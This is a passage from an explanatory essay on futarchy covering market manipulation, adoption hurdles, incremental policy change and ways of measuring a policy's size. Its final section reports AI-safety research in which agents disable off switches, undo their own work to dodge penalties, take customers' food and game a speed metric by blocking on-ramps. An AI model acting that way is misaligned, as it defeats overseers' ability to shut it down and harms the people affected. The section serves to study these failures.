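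Hanson's argument is strongest when someone is pushing the adoption price up. Each purchase makes adoption more likely, and so makes bets against the proposal more likely to count. A trader who ignored a bad proposal with a 5% chance of adoption would reconsider it once a buyer had raised that chance to 50%. The argument is weaker when someone pushes the adoption price down, because bets against that person become less likely to count.

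### Who pays for a manipulated decision

Manipulators lose money when they buy contracts for more than they are worth or sell them for less, unless the market cancels the trades.

| Aim | Trade | If the plan works | If the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bad proposal | Buy in the adoption market | Loss | Refund |
| Pass a bad proposal | Sell in the rejection market | Refund | Loss |
| Block a good proposal | Sell in the adoption market | Refund | Loss |
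| Block a good proposal | Buy in the rejection market | Loss | Refund |

A commenter on *Practical Futarchy Setup*, a plan for governing a token exchange, observed that a manipulator who trades only in the "fail" market can sometimes pass a proposal without risk, but this is true only if the manipulation is certain to succeed. Suppose a manipulator sells rejection contracts, which count only if the proposal is rejected, for 4 points less than they are worth. If the manipulation has a 20% chance of working, the manipulator expects to lose 3.2 points per contract and the buyers expect to gain the same amount. At a 90% chance, the buyers expect to gain only 0.4 points. Traders therefore have less incentive to oppose the manipulation as it looks more likely to work. Buying in the adoption market has the opposite effect, because opponents earn most when the manipulation is likely to work.

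A margin matters most to people who profit from the status quo, because it makes a good proposal easier to block. Suppose traders expect the index to be 103 with a congestion charge and 100 without it, and the rule requires a gain of at least 2 points. A haulage company that dislikes the charge has to hold the adoption price just below 102, so it sells contracts for about 1 point less than they are worth. If the charge is rejected, the company gets a refund. Without a margin, it would have to hold the price below 100 and sell for 3 points less than the contracts are worth, which would attract far more buyers. The margin also makes it harder to force through a worthless proposal, because its supporters have to keep the price 2 points too high.

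*Practical Futarchy Setup* deliberately favours the status quo even more by requiring a larger margin for more controversial proposals. It measures controversy by the share of tokens that holders have split to trade on the proposal. If holders have split half of all tokens, the acceptance price must be more than double the rejection price. *Practical Futarchy Setup* concedes that large holders could split tokens just to block a proposal, and suggests a settlement fee that grows with the margin.

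### A $1 million transfer

How much protection does a margin give against someone with a lot to gain? *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026), a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a proposer who asks an organisation to pay $1 million to the proposer's own consulting company for work it doesn't need. The organisation's token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. The rule requires the pass price to be at least 2% above the fail price, so the proposer offers to buy any number of pass tokens at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 each. Manipulation stops being profitable only when other people have sold the proposer

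$1,000,000 ÷ $0.04 = 25 million tokens.

If they sell 10 million, the proposer loses $400,000 on the tokens but still makes $600,000 overall. If the proposal fails, the market reverses the trades and the proposer loses only the cost of submitting it.

With a 5% hurdle, the proposer has to pay $1.05 per token, which is $0.07 too much, so sales of about 14.3 million tokens are enough to remove the profit. If holders sell only 10 million, the proposer is still $300,000 ahead, and the hurdle would have to be 8% for those sales to remove the profit. A higher price should also persuade more holders to sell, but someone who sells pass tokens gives up the token itself if the proposal passes. A holder who thinks the token is worth $1.50 may therefore refuse to sell at $1.05, even if the payment is clearly a waste.

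The protection also depends on how much the proposer takes. Suppose the holders' only loss is the money taken, and let L be that money as a share of the organisation's value and h the hurdle. The share of all tokens that holders must sell to make the plan unprofitable is

L ÷ (L + h).

| Share of value taken | 2% hurdle | 5% hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 9% |
| 2% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 91% | 80% |

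A higher threshold helps prevent small thefts but does little to stop someone from looting the treasury. The organisation then depends on most holders noticing and selling. Letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal would also help, though they could lose heavily if they misjudged it.

A reply to the post argues that the danger is mostly theoretical. If an organisation approved one such payment, holders would expect further payments and might value the token 5% to 10% lower instead of 2% lower. At 10% lower, with a 2% hurdle, the proposer would overpay by $0.12 per token, and sales of 8.3 million tokens would be enough. The post's author answers that many holders value the token far above its market price and still wouldn't sell.

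A higher hurdle can also make sceptics more willing to bet against a vague proposal. In another of the post's examples, a proposer asks for $750,000 for a package of trading services but keeps the terms secret. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the package is bad and the token will be worth $0.994, and a 40% chance that the package is excellent and the token will be worth $1.08. Selling a million pass tokens at $1.02 would gain $26,000 or lose $60,000, for an expected loss of $8,400, so the sceptic doesn't trade. If a 5% hurdle forced the proposer to pay $1.05, the same sale would gain $56,000 or lose $30,000, for an expected profit of $21,600.

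Other proposers might do the promised work only if they have to. Suppose a proposer would receive $300,000 for work that costs $180,000, and the token would be worth $0.99 if the proposal passed and nobody did the work. With a 2% hurdle, the proposer could skip the work and buy tokens at $1.02, losing $0.03 on each. This costs less than doing the work as long as holders sell fewer than 6 million tokens. With a 5% hurdle, the loss per token rises to $0.06 and the limit falls to 3 million, provided the finished work would justify a price of $1.05.

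### Threats

A proposer who can make rejection harmful to the token doesn't need to manipulate prices to get a proposal passed. In the post's example, a trading firm asks for a $500,000 grant in return for services worth $100,000. The token is worth $0.99 with the grant and would normally be worth $1.00 without it. The firm then threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails, and the fail price drops to $0.965. With a 2% hurdle, the pass price has to reach only $0.984, so the proposal passes. With a 5% hurdle, it would have to reach $1.013, so the proposal fails. But if the firm could do enough damage to lower the fail price to $0.94, the grant would pass even with the 5% hurdle.

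The prices in this example are accurate, because the organisation would be better off paying. A status-quo default gives no protection, since the firm has changed what happens after a rejection. An organisation known for never paying would attract fewer threats, but it can't build that reputation if its rule compares only two prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that human reviewers block or penalise such proposals. Reviewers with that power could also approve their own bad proposals and block proposals from other people.

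Hanson thinks it unlikely that anyone could bias a national decision this way. Few people can do serious damage to a whole country, and those who can would have to convince traders that they would do it after one decision but not the other. He gives the example of Roger Duronio, who bet about $20,000 in 2002 that PaineWebber's share price would fall and then sabotaged a thousand of its computers. The price did not fall, and Duronio was soon caught. But some threats are legal and public. If a carmaker says it will close a plant unless it gets a subsidy, traders may well believe it.

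### What the evidence on manipulation covers

Hanson's case that traders can't simply buy policies relies on a 2004 paper with the economist Ryan Oprea. Suppose traders know that a stadium's owner wants a high price but not how badly. They correct for the push they expect, perhaps 2 points. The price then ends up a point too high if the owner pushes it up by 3, and a point too low if the owner pushes it up by 1. The manipulation adds noise but no average bias. The money that manipulators lose also attracts speculators, who study the stadium more carefully, so the price can become more accurate. Hanson reports that laboratory experiments published in 2006 and 2007 confirmed this, as did field studies.

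The argument requires other traders to have plenty of money and a real prospect of profit. They have that prospect when a manipulator buys in the adoption market, but much less of it when the haulage company sells there, because if the company succeeds, everyone who traded against it gets a refund.

In MetaDAO's first months, Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation, proposed to buy tokens from MetaDAO below the market price and tried to get the proposal passed by bidding up the pass market. MetaDAO's founder, known as Proph3t, recalled in *Revolutionizing Governance*, an episode of the podcast Behind The Screen with Gramajo, that Hawkins spent $250,000 on these bids. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, also based on an interview with Proph3t, puts the proposed purchase at $50,000 and adds that some bids were at about twice the token's value. Other traders sold to Hawkins, expecting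 to buy the tokens back for less if the proposal passed, and the proposal failed. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance*, an early guide to the platform, gives the hurdle for passing as 5%, with ten days of trading.

Proph3t's word "spent" is misleading because the proposal failed and the market reversed the trades. Hawkins got his money back, and the traders who stopped him earned nothing from those sales. They sold because they would have profited if the proposal had passed, as Hanson's argument predicts. But if Hawkins had bought $250,000 of tokens at twice their value and the proposal had passed, he would have lost about $125,000, more than twice the size of the purchase he wanted. An attack that would lose money even if it succeeded is a much easier test than the $1 million transfer. These markets were also fairly small, with $100,000 to $500,000 of trading each, and Proph3t called their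 liquidity better than expected but not ideal.

A later proposal made manipulation less attractive without changing the hurdle. In February 2024, Hawkins and 0xNallok offered in *Proposal 8* to buy $100,000 of tokens at the average pass price, with a minimum of $200 per token. At the market price of about $696, Hawkins would have received about 144 tokens. If he had doubled the pass price by bidding, he would have received half as many.

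### When adoption itself is news

Honest traders can produce a misleading price gap too, because of decision selection bias. The blogger Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads. A day before trading ends, the organisers reveal which kind of coin B is. When trading ends, they flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

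Coin A is slightly better, but a contract on coin B is worth almost $1 before the announcement of whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, traders will choose it and the contract will pay. If it always lands tails, they will choose coin A and everyone who bet on coin B will get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on the prediction-market site Manifold, where traders bid coin B far above coin A.

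In Dynomight's second version, unlike the first, prices might still be wrong when trading ends. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's nature, so half the time the market closes before the announcement. If traders choose coin B whenever the market closes first, a bet on coin B counts 79.5% of the time and pays out 59% of the time, so it is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents.

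Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that basing decisions on such prices would be a mistake. He argues that the bias arises only when new information arrives after people set prices and before the decision. The short window and insider trades he had already proposed would prevent this. If organisers don't know when they will want to decide, they can open a market before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

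A margin is a poor substitute for those precautions. Suppose coin A is the status quo and coin B needs a price at least 15 cents higher. At 74 cents, coin B would fail. But if it could never win an early close, bets on it would count only after an announcement that it always lands heads, so a contract would be worth $1 and easily clear the margin. The consistent outcome is a price of 75 cents, right at the threshold, with coin B winning about 92% of early closes. Even with a margin of 30 cents, it would win about 19% of them. A higher margin raises the price of a bet that counts only after adoption, because adoption then requires better news.

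Proposers can exploit this by leaving something important unsettled. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a $600,000 marketing campaign that has a 20% chance of including a joint promotion with a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it, so it loses $280,000 on average. If a $300,000 gain raises the token price by 1% and the campaign passes only if the promotion goes ahead, the pass price is $1.02, which clears a 2% hurdle. Some bad versions would also pass, which would weaken the effect. A 5% hurdle would stop this campaign, but not one that has a 10% chance of being worth $2.1 million and is worth $100,000 otherwise, which would lose $300,000 on average.

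### The bronze bull

Futarchy's critics also argue that this bias can arise when the market alone makes the decision. Suppose someone proposes building a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would slightly lower welfare, but traders may believe that a market would approve it only in a strong economy.

To put numbers on this, suppose the index will be 105 in a strong economy and 95 in a weak one, both are equally likely, and the bull would cost half a point. If the market approves the bull in 70% of strong economies and 30% of weak ones, approval raises the chance of a strong economy to 70% and rejection lowers it to 30%. The price gap is then

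10 × (0.7 − 0.3) − 0.5 = 3.5 points,

and the bull passes a margin of 3.

The opposite can happen to a bailout. Suppose it would raise the index by 2 points, but the market approves bailouts in 30% of strong economies and 70% of weak ones. That approval pattern contributes −4 points to the gap, so the gap is −4 + 2 = −2 points and the market rejects the bailout. A margin of 4 would stop the bull but would also make the bailout even harder to approve. A margin can correct this bias only when the bias favours change.

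The argument's weak point is its assumption that approval reveals something about the economy. If traders can already see that the economy is strong, they should expect 104.5 with the bull and 105 without it, and the bull should fail. But if everyone expects it to pass, they also expect all bets in the rejection market to be refunded. Nobody has much reason to correct a rejection price of 101, so the bull still passes.

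A trader with enough money could break this pattern by buying rejection contracts until their price rose above 104.5. The bull would fail, and contracts bought for as little as 101 would pay 105. With a margin of 3, the trader would only have to push the price above 101.5. The margin helps here, but it would make blocking a good proposal easier by the same amount.

Deciding some cases at random would also weaken the link between approval and the economy. A short, announced decision window is less demanding, but it conflicts with other cautious rules. Hanson's two-week price test and MetaDAO's averaging both reduce noise, but they leave more time for news to arrive between the first prices that count and the decision.

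## Limiting the size of each policy change

In the fertiliser example, a step-size cap guarded against omitted harms that grew faster than the gains on the index. Another, older argument for small steps is that people learn as they go. It was written with legislatures and civil servants in mind, and parts of it fit decision markets badly.

### Muddling through

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, compared two ways an administrator might make policy on inflation. In the first, the root method, the administrator lists every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and decides how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator then uses economic theory to compare every possible policy, including strict central control and a completely free market. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem.

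An administrator using the branch method, or muddling through, aims mainly to keep prices level, compares a few policies close to the present one, and expects to revisit the choice soon. Suppose two policies are the same except that one brings slightly lower inflation and the other slightly lower unemployment. The administrator chooses ends and means together by deciding whether that difference in inflation is worth that difference in unemployment, without having to rank the two goals in general.

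The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* summarises Lindblom's incremental method as openly neglecting important outcomes, alternatives and values. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts his defence that every important interest has a watchdog, so an agency that overlooks a river, for example, will soon hear from anglers.

Futarchy is closer to Lindblom's root method. Legislators settle the ends in advance by defining the welfare index, and traders then consider only the means. A cap on each policy change would add Lindblom's small steps, but ends and means would be considered together only when legislators revised the index between steps.

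The philosopher Karl Popper made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed rebuilding a society from a blueprint, because when many things change at once nobody can tell which change caused which result. He preferred piecemeal engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time and watch for unwanted effects. A piecemeal reform can still be big. Popper's examples included health and unemployment insurance, and a tight cap might prevent a country from introducing either in one step.

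### When small steps are safe

Small policy changes are safer than large ones if errors show up quickly, harm grows with the size of the change, and later changes can correct earlier ones.

Smaller policy changes do less harm when they are mistaken, but the harm is also harder to detect. Suppose unrelated events move the index up or down each year, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a policy lowers the index by 2 points, its effect is twice the size of the noise after one year. If it lowers the index by 0.2 points, it takes 100 years of data to see the effect as clearly, because the noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. Trying the policy in some districts and comparing them with the others would be much faster. Harm to values the index leaves out may take longest to notice.

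Harm also has to grow more than proportionally with the size of the reform. Suppose a reform of size d causes disruption worth 0.1d² points. One reform of size 10 does 10 points of harm, while ten reforms of size 1, with time to settle in between, do 1 point in total. If harm were proportional to d, splitting the reform would not reduce it. Splitting would also not help if harm depended on where society ended up rather than how fast it got there, unless people used the extra time to notice the harm and stop.

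Later policy changes don't always fix the problems that earlier ones cause. In a model by Li (2015), policymakers with conflicting aims add rules that cancel out each other's effects, but every new rule makes the law more complicated, which results in a lasting "policy kludge". Traders in a decision market all forecast the same index, so they have less reason to undo each other's work until legislators redefine the index. However, Li's model also predicts more kludge where institutions make policy hard to change, as a cap does. At the least, a cap shouldn't apply to the repeal of a recent mistake.

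### When present policy is a poor starting point

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps make sense only if present policy is broadly satisfactory and if both the problems and the ways of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise, Dror argued, muddling through gives officials a respectable excuse for inertia. If a country's index is 30 points below what better policies could achieve, and a cap limits progress to about 1 point a year, the country needs about 30 years to catch up. A cap could also make the response to a new virus too slow, since the country might have only a few weeks to act.

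The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that many small decisions follow from a few fundamental ones, such as going to war, and that nobody makes those by comparing slight variations on present policy. He proposed combining a rough survey of all the options with close study of a few. A weather service could similarly use one camera to cover the whole sky and another to examine whatever looks unusual.

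A decision market could try to provide the rough survey by pricing large reforms that the cap forbids, but the prices would not be very informative unless those reforms had a real chance of adoption, perhaps because legislators could lift the cap for a particular reform. Without that chance, every bet on adopting them ends in a refund, so traders have no reason to price them carefully.

### Policies that need a minimum size

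On 3 September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, a change it could not sensibly have made in small steps.

Vaccination also has a threshold. Suppose each infected person would infect four others if nobody were immune. If a share v of the population has had a perfect vaccine, each case infects only

4 × (1 − v)

others, so outbreaks die out once coverage exceeds 75%. Lower coverage is still useful against most diseases. In the standard epidemic model, an unchecked outbreak of this disease would eventually infect about 98% of people with no vaccination and about 26% with 60% coverage.

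Vaccinating too few children against rubella can be worse than vaccinating none. Rubella is usually mild in children but can severely damage a fetus. Greece began vaccinating one-year-olds around 1975 without a plan for reaching high coverage, and coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s. Fewer children caught the disease, so more women reached pregnancy without immunity. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 1999 that an epidemic in 1993 led to what was probably the country's largest outbreak of congenital rubella since 1950.

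A cap can sometimes accommodate a threshold policy by limiting the area the policy covers instead of its intensity. Enough doses for 10% of a country's population would cover 90% of a region with a ninth of its people. This helps if few people travel in and out of the region, but it wouldn't have helped Sweden.

### Reforms that work only together

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, a step toward meeting the others may make things worse.

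Suppose one company makes all of a country's fertiliser. Buyers will pay $100 for the first tonne and $1 less for each further tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $50 of damage to rivers. This time the index includes that damage. The company makes only 40 tonnes to keep the price high, whereas competing companies would make 80. The government could break up the monopoly, tax fertiliser at $50 a tonne, or do both. The net benefit below is the fertiliser's value to buyers minus the cost of production and the damage to rivers.

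| Reform | Tonnes a year | Net benefit a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $400 |
| Break-up only | 80 | −$800 |
| Tax only | 15 | $337.50 |
| Both | 30 | $450 |

Adopting both reforms is best, but either one alone is worse than neither. If a cap allowed only one reform at a time, and traders judged each as though the other would not follow, the country would adopt neither and stay at $400.

Traders who look ahead can do better. If the break-up follows one year after the tax, the country loses $62.50 in the first year and gains $50 in every later year, so traders who expect this would favour starting with the tax if their contract covers three years or more. Starting with the break-up would lose the country $1,200 in the first year, which would take another 24 years to make up.

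Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem does not imply that partial reforms usually fail. A government can judge reforms separately when they hardly affect each other, but when they interact, their order matters. In the simulations in *Dealing with complexity* (2015), designers who gradually widened the part of a system they were working on could end up with a better system than those who worked on all of it at once, though this advantage could disappear under time pressure. It helped to start with the most influential elements and leave the most dependent ones until later. Some steps could be large as long as they came early, and a cap that is the same for every step would rule those out.

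### Bendor's model

Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, turned Lindblom's informal argument into a formal model. Two of Lindblom's less controversial ideas are that it helps to return to a problem repeatedly and to have several people work on it. Both hold in the model if policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. For example, if three agencies each have an independent 30% chance of finding an improvement, there is a 66% chance that at least one will. But if the housing agency's improvement makes traffic worse, the city may be no better off. Bendor shows that under some realistic kinds of conflict even these two ideas are wrong.

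Bendor finds that Lindblom's best-known claim, that it is better to search close to present policy, is invalid in many plausible settings. This doesn't prove that bold searches are generally better. The result also concerns how well policymakers find good policies, not how well a cap protects values missing from an index.

A wider search could gain more than a narrow one even if it led to more errors. Suppose nearby policies change the index by +1 or −1 point with equal probability, and distant ones by +5 or −5. A government that could always tell good from bad would gain an average of 0.5 points per proposal from nearby policies and 2.5 from distant ones. Clausen's *Jonathan Bendor* (2015) reports Bendor's view that judging radically different options is bound to involve many errors. But in this example, a government that judged distant policies correctly only 60% of the time would do as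 well as one that judged nearby policies perfectly. Forecasting difficulty alone is therefore a rather weak reason for a cap. The case is stronger if distant policies also do more harm to values the index omits.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that Lindblom's complete strategy had almost disappeared, but that parts of it, such as local search, repeated adaptation and the use of many minds, were thriving separately in fields such as computer science. People often combine these parts with optimization, which Lindblom's approach avoided. A capped decision market would be another such combination.

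### How budgets move

Annual changes in government budgets bunch more tightly around zero than in a bell curve, with fewer moderate changes and many more very large ones. If governments made only small, independent adjustments, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this pure incremental model demonstrably wrong.

Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found this mix of small and large changes in many Western democracies, under both parliamentary and presidential systems. In most systems, budget increases were more prone to sudden jumps than cuts were, and local governments' budgets jumped less. The paper describes the changes with a power function, in which very large changes are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Jones later co-wrote a warning, summarised in Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log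 Plots Mislead*, that the graphs researchers often use to identify power laws can be misleading. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the mix of small and large changes.

A cap on the size of each budget change would leave most changes alone and still block much of the total change. Suppose 90 of 100 budget changes are 1% and the other ten are 30%. The ten large changes make up 77% of the total. A 5% cap would not affect the 90 small changes but would reduce the total by 64%. Under this cap, a government that wanted to raise spending by 30% would need six years at 5% a year.

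Budget data show how big the jumps were, but not which ones did good. A cap would limit both a panicked overreaction and an overdue response to an epidemic. A common explanation for the jumps is that governments can attend to only a few issues at a time, so pressure for change builds up on the others. A decision market might need fewer jumps, because anyone who could afford the fee could propose a correction while the problem was still small.

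### Bargaining and prices

Legislatures often make small changes even when no rule requires it. Participants can check one another, which makes sweeping changes harder than small ones, as EBSCO explains for US budgets, which the president and Congress both partly control. In a decision market, by contrast, a proposer needs no coalition, and the same price test applies to a new tax credit and to a complete overhaul of the tax system. Keeping changes small therefore requires a cap in the market's rules.

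The cap would not reproduce legislative bargaining, though. A legislator from a river district might get the fertiliser subsidy amended before it passed, whereas a cap would only make it smaller. A legislature can also agree to a very large step in an emergency.

Some critics see futarchy as too top-down for a complex world. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that bills and orders are top-down by nature, and that any way of choosing them has to deal with complexity. He also doesn't think a nation would need a separate limit on the pace of change. He argues that speculators would take disruption into account, so policy would change only as fast as they thought best by the legislature's definition of welfare.

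Suppose a city can merge its hospitals in one year or in five. Taking into account cancelled operations and departing staff, traders expect the quick merger to raise the index by 3 points and the slow one by 3.5. Even without a cap, the market would choose the slow merger, and a cap that stretched it to ten years would only delay the benefits.

Now suppose traders expect the quick merger to raise the index by 4 points, but it would also break up long-standing teams and cut patients off from doctors they trust. The index omits this harm, which is equivalent to a loss of 2 points. The slow merger would cause a loss of only 0.5 points. The quick merger is then worth 2 points overall and the slow one 3, but the market chooses the quick one because traders expect it to raise the index more.

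Legislators could correct this without a cap by subtracting points from the index for abrupt change, as Hanson suggests for a central bank. Subtracting 1 point for the quick merger would be enough to reverse the decision. An emergency vaccination programme with a forecast gain of 30 points would still pass, but so would a policy that gained 30 points by exploiting a flaw in the index.

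## Measuring the size of a policy change

A cap on policy changes is usable only if people can say how big a change is. They need a baseline to compare the result with, and a measure of the distance between the two. AI researchers have studied both problems in detail. A robot carrying a box across a room may break whatever is in its path, and nobody can list in advance everything it should leave alone. One remedy is an impact penalty, which lowers the robot's score for changing the world, whatever the change is. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score as

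task reward − b × distance from the baseline,

where b sets how heavily impact counts. The robot will then walk around a vase to avoid the penalty, but will still break eggs if someone wants an omelette badly enough.

In a decision market, this formula would act as an adoption margin that grows with the policy's size. If b is 0.5, a policy of size 4 needs a forecast gain of more than 2 points, and a policy of size 20 needs more than 10. A cap blocks any policy above the size limit, however good its forecast is.

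### Three baselines for one housing subsidy

Suppose a city has 100,000 homes when it starts using a decision market. Over the next ten years, private builders will add 10,000 homes. The market's first decision is to approve a zoning reform, which will add another 8,000. Someone now proposes a building subsidy that would add 3,000 more, for a total of 121,000.

| Baseline | Homes in the baseline | Size of the subsidy |
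|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 100,000 | 21,000 |
| The world if the market had never acted | 110,000 | 11,000 |
| The world without this step | 118,000 | 3,000 |

With a cap of 5,000 homes, the subsidy is allowed only if the city compares it with the world without this step.

Measuring from the starting state counts homes that private builders would have built anyway as part of the subsidy's effect. It also favors blocking outside change, because a ban on all new building would keep the total at 100,000 and so have a size of zero. Krakovna and colleagues call such blocking interference. In their example, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating it would be irreversible.

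The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the market never acted, which leaves the private builders out of the calculation. But the zoning reform still counts, and repealing it would reduce the measured change from 8,000 homes to zero. A system can therefore reduce a continuing penalty for its impact by undoing its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have without the robot.

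In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Each change counts only once, so the robot gains nothing by putting the vase back. This is the natural baseline for a decision market, which already forecasts the world without the proposal. But the baseline resets after every step, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

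The stepwise baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then counts as no change, because the crash would have spilled it too. Now suppose 6,000 households will lose their homes unless the city renews a rent subsidy each year. Renewing it counts as a change for 6,000 households, while a plan to evict those households counts as no change. The city could instead use a baseline in which events take their usual course and legislators renew the subsidy, but someone has to decide what is usual.

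The measured size of a change also depends on the date of the comparison. The day after the city approves the building subsidy, it has no new homes, so an immediate comparison would show no change. The city would need forecasts for a date late enough to include most of the building. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a robot disables its off switch shortly before it would have been shut down. The penalty is 1 if the comparison covers only the next step, and 250 if it looks ahead to the shutdown.

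The baseline for measuring a policy's size can differ from the one for measuring its benefit. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes a baseline that measures impact from a reference value that shows how well a system is doing. The city could judge the subsidy's benefit against what would happen without it, but measure the total change in housing from a fixed year.

### Reachability and attainable utility

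One simple measure of distance is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. This treats all irreversible changes alike, so a robot that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, asks how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach. If reaching state s from state x takes N steps, its reachability is

R(x; s) = γ^N,

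where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and a state that nobody can reach scores zero. The distance is then the average over all states s of

max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose a city owns a riverside site that it could turn into housing, a school, a park or a port within two years. If γ is 0.9 a year, each use has a reachability of 0.81. The city then builds flats, which would take 12 years to replace with anything else. The reachability of the other three uses falls by 0.53, to 0.28, so the distance is 3 × 0.53 ÷ 4, or about 0.40. If the city instead sold the site for housing and could never get it back, the distance would be 0.61.

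This works for one site but not for a whole city, because the full calculation compares every pair of possible states of the world. A world described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner and colleagues' method, uses a short list of goals instead of every possible state. Let Q_i(a) be the best score the agent could reach on goal i after taking action a. The size of the action is

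sum of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| ÷ sum of Q_i(nothing).

Suppose the goals are affordable rents, green space and jobs. Without the building subsidy, a later government that pursued only one goal could reach 60 points on rents, 80 on green space or 60 on jobs. With the subsidy, it could reach 70, 68 or 52. Counting gains and losses alike, the changes add up to 30 points (10 + 12 + 8). The scores without the subsidy add up to 200, so the subsidy has a size of 15%.

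The goals on the list don't have to include the one people care about. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will probably protect the equipment too.

AUP counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a robot could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on leaves it able to do more. Similarly, a law that let the city seize any property would make all three goals easier for the city to achieve. Relative reachability would put the law's size near zero, while AUP would treat it as a very large change. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes, such as a cheaper way to build homes.

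*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that AUP protects the agent's own options, not other people's. This is a serious problem for a policy cap, because evicting 5,000 tenants might leave the city government with all its previous options even though the tenants have lost their homes. A city would have to measure residents' options, perhaps separately for tenants, owners and people without a home.

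### From gridworlds to AI agents

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and distance measure in gridworlds, which are small simulations on a grid. They scored the best possible behaviour as 1 and the unsafe behaviour as 0. In the sushi restaurant, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding relative reachability or attainable utility with a starting-state baseline reduced the score to 0, because the robot took the customer's food. With the vase, a robot with no penalty scored 0.98, while one using relative reachability with an inaction baseline and discounting scored 0. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline can therefore be worse than no penalty. Both distance measures did well in all the main tests when combined with the stepwise baseline.

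Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, also reported in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A version of AUP that planned ahead passed all five. The inaction version failed the vase test, the version that counted only losses disabled its off switch, and the starting-state version failed two tests. Five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. But when the penalty's weight exceeded 1, the robot never finished its task.

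Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single extra goal, which the system learned from random exploration. In the one task where the world kept changing by itself, the AUP agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. In another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. An agent penalized for any difference from the starting state often caused less damage than the AUP agent in the static tasks, but in the changing world it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

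Recent work mostly adapts these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's goals with scores from any group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight according to how often things go wrong. A city could make the same adjustment for harms that people notice quickly. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) uses a shared declaration covering each tool's actions to apply ideas about recovery and side effects to AI agents that use software tools.

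*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured the effects of a penalty when AI agents do favours for one another that could damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from agents helping less. The penalty specified the harm to avoid, which is easier than penalising every kind of change.

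### Distance from ordinary behaviour

Another approach is to penalise a system for departing from what a trusted decision-maker usually does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why this might work. People choose an imperfect measure because, under ordinary behaviour, it tends to rise and fall with what they want. When people drive normally, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. In a traffic simulator, an AI system that controlled some of the cars and maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while the cars on the ramps stopped completely.

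Let r be the correlation between the index and true value across ordinary policies. Let G be a new policy's gain on the index compared with the ordinary average and V its true gain, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

V ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how unusual the new behaviour is compared with the old. It equals the average of (new frequency ÷ old frequency) over the new behaviour, minus 1.

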